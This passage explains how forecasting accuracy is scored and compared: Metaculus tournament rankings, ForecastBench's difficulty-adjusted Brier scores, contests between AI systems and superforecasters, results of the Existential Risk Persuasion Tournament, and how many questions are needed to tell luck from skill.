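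In tournaments, Metaculus scores a skipped question as 0 and ranks forecasters by total score. This rewards good forecasters for answering every question, but someone who expects to do worse than the field on a question gains by skipping it. Metaculus's separate peer accuracy leaderboard uses average scores, so that people who research a few questions deeply can also do well. Choosing between totals and averages can change the rankings a great deal. In the site's early 2026 contest, two AI programs had averages high enough for the top five, but they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions and ranked 41st and 21st by total score.

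### Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions

The other remedy is to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from the score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of AI forecasters that generates new questions automatically. Systems join at different times, so they can't all answer the same questions. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms and ask, for example, whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half apply fixed templates to public data and ask, for example, whether a measure of inflation will have risen by a certain date.

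For a question from a prediction platform, ForecastBench takes the squared error of the market price as the difficulty. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. Dominus gives the calculation for their median forecasts:

- superforecasters' Brier score: 0.0830
- market's Brier score on the same questions: 0.1003
- adjusted score: 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

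A negative score means that the superforecasters beat the market. Their raw score of 0.0830 would not have shown this, because they were given harder questions than usual. The market price averages 0.0769 across all the market questions on ForecastBench, so a program that merely copied up-to-date prices on a typical set would seem better than the superforecasters.

For questions made from public data, which have no market price, ForecastBench uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates all the effects together. This allows comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same question, as long as other forecasters connect them through shared questions. If system A beats system B by 0.02 on the questions they share, and B beats a human panel by 0.01 on other questions, the model would put A about 0.03 ahead of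 the panel. But if each gap is uncertain by 0.02 in either direction, and the errors are independent, their sum is uncertain by about 0.028, nearly as much as the estimated lead. Each additional link adds uncertainty. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best AI model in their October 2025 comparison, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them was entirely an extrapolation through other models.

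In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, the adjusted score came closest to ranking forecasters by their true skill. Its rank correlation with the true order was 0.91 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's squared error rose, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds as much. Subtracting the market's error therefore makes the average forecaster look better than they should on a set of hard questions. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions has a negligible effect, changing their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

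ForecastBench publishes its results on another scale, the Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect and, as Epoch AI explains, 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess. For market questions the index is

100 × (1 − √(average market score + adjusted score)).

The figures above give 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6. The superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April 2026. Their forecasts were already almost two years old and hadn't changed, but the questions' average difficulty had risen. Comparing a system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would give the superforecasters a 4.7-point lead that came only from the difference in dates.

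### Contests between people and AI systems

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The institute acknowledged that the comparison's main weakness was that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024.

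Much of the argument that followed was about which questions should count. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the public-data questions by May. The institute considers these questions well suited to machines because they require looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. It considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement, and on those only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally. Since the superforecasters have 521 resolved public-data questions and 57 resolved market questions, each market question counts about nine times as much as a public-data question.

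On market questions, ForecastBench can show forecasters the market price, which they can then copy. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. When the institute ran its own basic models, their typical index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. According to Dominus, they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters also saw prices, so this doesn't make the comparison with them unfair, but a good score on these questions is hard to interpret without knowing what copying the price would have scored.

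Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that a system that keeps improving was being compared with human forecasts from a single round in July 2024. The difficulty adjustment can correct for how hard that round's questions were, but it can't show how accurate superforecasters would be in 2026, when they can use AI themselves. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

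Metaculus avoids most of these disputes by giving people and programs the same questions at the same time. In its contest of early 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions that the programs were answering. Metaculus drew the 99 at random, with some limits to space out the schedule. The professionals had three days for each question. The programs answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the combined forecast of the ten people with that of ten programs, which it had selected by their results on other questions so that luck on the 99 couldn't affect the choice.

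The programs trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question on a scale like the peer score's, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Metaculus warns against reading this as a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish one. The programs were ahead on numerical questions but behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, and without the numerical questions they would have trailed by about 2.8 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, so they would have clearly won a contest that counted wins. The average gap was small because many of the programs' wins were by larger margins.

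### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed comparison of superforecasters with subject experts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people from the two groups forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic about the long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. One hope was that short-term accuracy would eventually show whose long-term views deserved more trust.

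By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

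The groups were nearly equal on average, but they differed widely on AI. For four AI results, the institute published the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
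| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave what happened two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but even they gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance. Language models improved faster than most participants expected, which affected all four results, so these aren't four separate tests. If progress had stalled, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate than the experts.

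On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, millions of tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

In both fields, the specialists expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI results may reflect real knowledge of the field, but they would look much the same if specialists tended to expect a lot from whatever technology they study.

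Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules are hard to beat on such questions, but that doesn't excuse the forecasters, who could have used them too. Comparing only superforecasters, experts and the public would have made the first two groups look very good.

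The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than assuming nothing would change, but none that they were more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. Because of this gain from combining forecasts, a verifier should compare individuals with individuals and medians with medians. An expert who is less accurate than the median forecast of 39 superforecasters might still be more accurate than most of the 39.

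So far, short-term accuracy has not helped to judge long-term views. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the people who worry about extinction nor those who don't have been shown to be more accurate.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy poorly. Suppose only 30% of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.25 between skill and views on risk would then show up as 0.25 × √0.3 = 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a true correlation of that size.

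The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he hasn't, both groups will get excellent Brier scores (0.0001 and 0.0081), and the question will hardly separate them. If he has, both will score badly, but the superforecasters' 0.98 will be clearly worse than the experts' 0.83.

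### How luck produces good records

Suppose 1,000 people each predict ten yes/no events by flipping a coin. Each person's chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average about one person will have a perfect record.

| Correct calls out of ten | Expected number of people out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All ten | 1 |
| At least nine | 11 |
| At least eight | 55 |

If about 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. Others may mistake that person's luck for skill, and the ten results alone would not show the difference. The person's next ten predictions probably would, since a coin-flipper gets only five out of ten right on average.

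Perfect records are far more common when the questions are easy. If each of ten events has an 80% chance of happening and everyone predicts that all ten will happen, each person has an 11% chance of a perfect record. If they all answer the same ten questions, either everyone has a perfect record or nobody does. A verifier who hears of someone with ten correct AI forecasts should therefore ask how many people were forecasting and how predictable the events were.

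By 11 August 2026, 527 entries on ForecastBench had at least 50 resolved market questions, and Dominus tested whether each had beaten the market price it was shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Two came close: Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median, with 0.017. But about 90 entries might plausibly have been no better or worse than the market, and about two of those would seem to beat it by chance alone.

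Dominus argues that these two results can be taken at face value because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks before the analysis. This argument works well for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark as a point of reference from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi's system in July for being at the top of the table, and many of the questions that put it there probably also count in the August test. A test using only questions that resolve after July would avoid this overlap.

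Luck also matters when there are only two forecasters. Suppose one is really better than the other by 0.02 Brier points, and they answer the same questions. On any single question the difference between their squared gaps varies a lot, say with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15 ÷ √n. For a 95% interval around a gap of 0.02 to exclude zero,

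1.96 × 0.15 ÷ √n must be less than 0.02, so n must be more than (1.96 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 216.

They therefore need about 200 questions. The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 35 |
| 0.02 | 216 |
| 0.01 | 864 |

Even these figures are optimistic. With 216 questions, the observed gap will fall below 0.02 about half the time and so will not be significant. A significant result 80% of the time requires about 440 questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent.

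Comparing two forecasters takes far fewer questions when both answer the same ones. If they answer separate sets, and the squared gaps on each set have a standard deviation of 0.2, each needs about 770 questions to establish the same difference of 0.02, because variation in question difficulty no longer cancels out.

The same formula applies to the Metaculus contest. Its published interval implies that the difference between the two teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the professionals' true lead is 1.25 points, confirming it would take about 800 shared questions, eight times as many as the two teams had.

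Most personal records of AI forecasts are much shorter than that. Brundage's eleven scored forecasts are enough to distinguish him from a rival who answered the same questions only if their scores differ by about 0.09 or more. If two people forecast the same questions and 30 of them resolve each year, it would take about seven years to establish a difference of 0.02, and either person might improve or get worse in that time.
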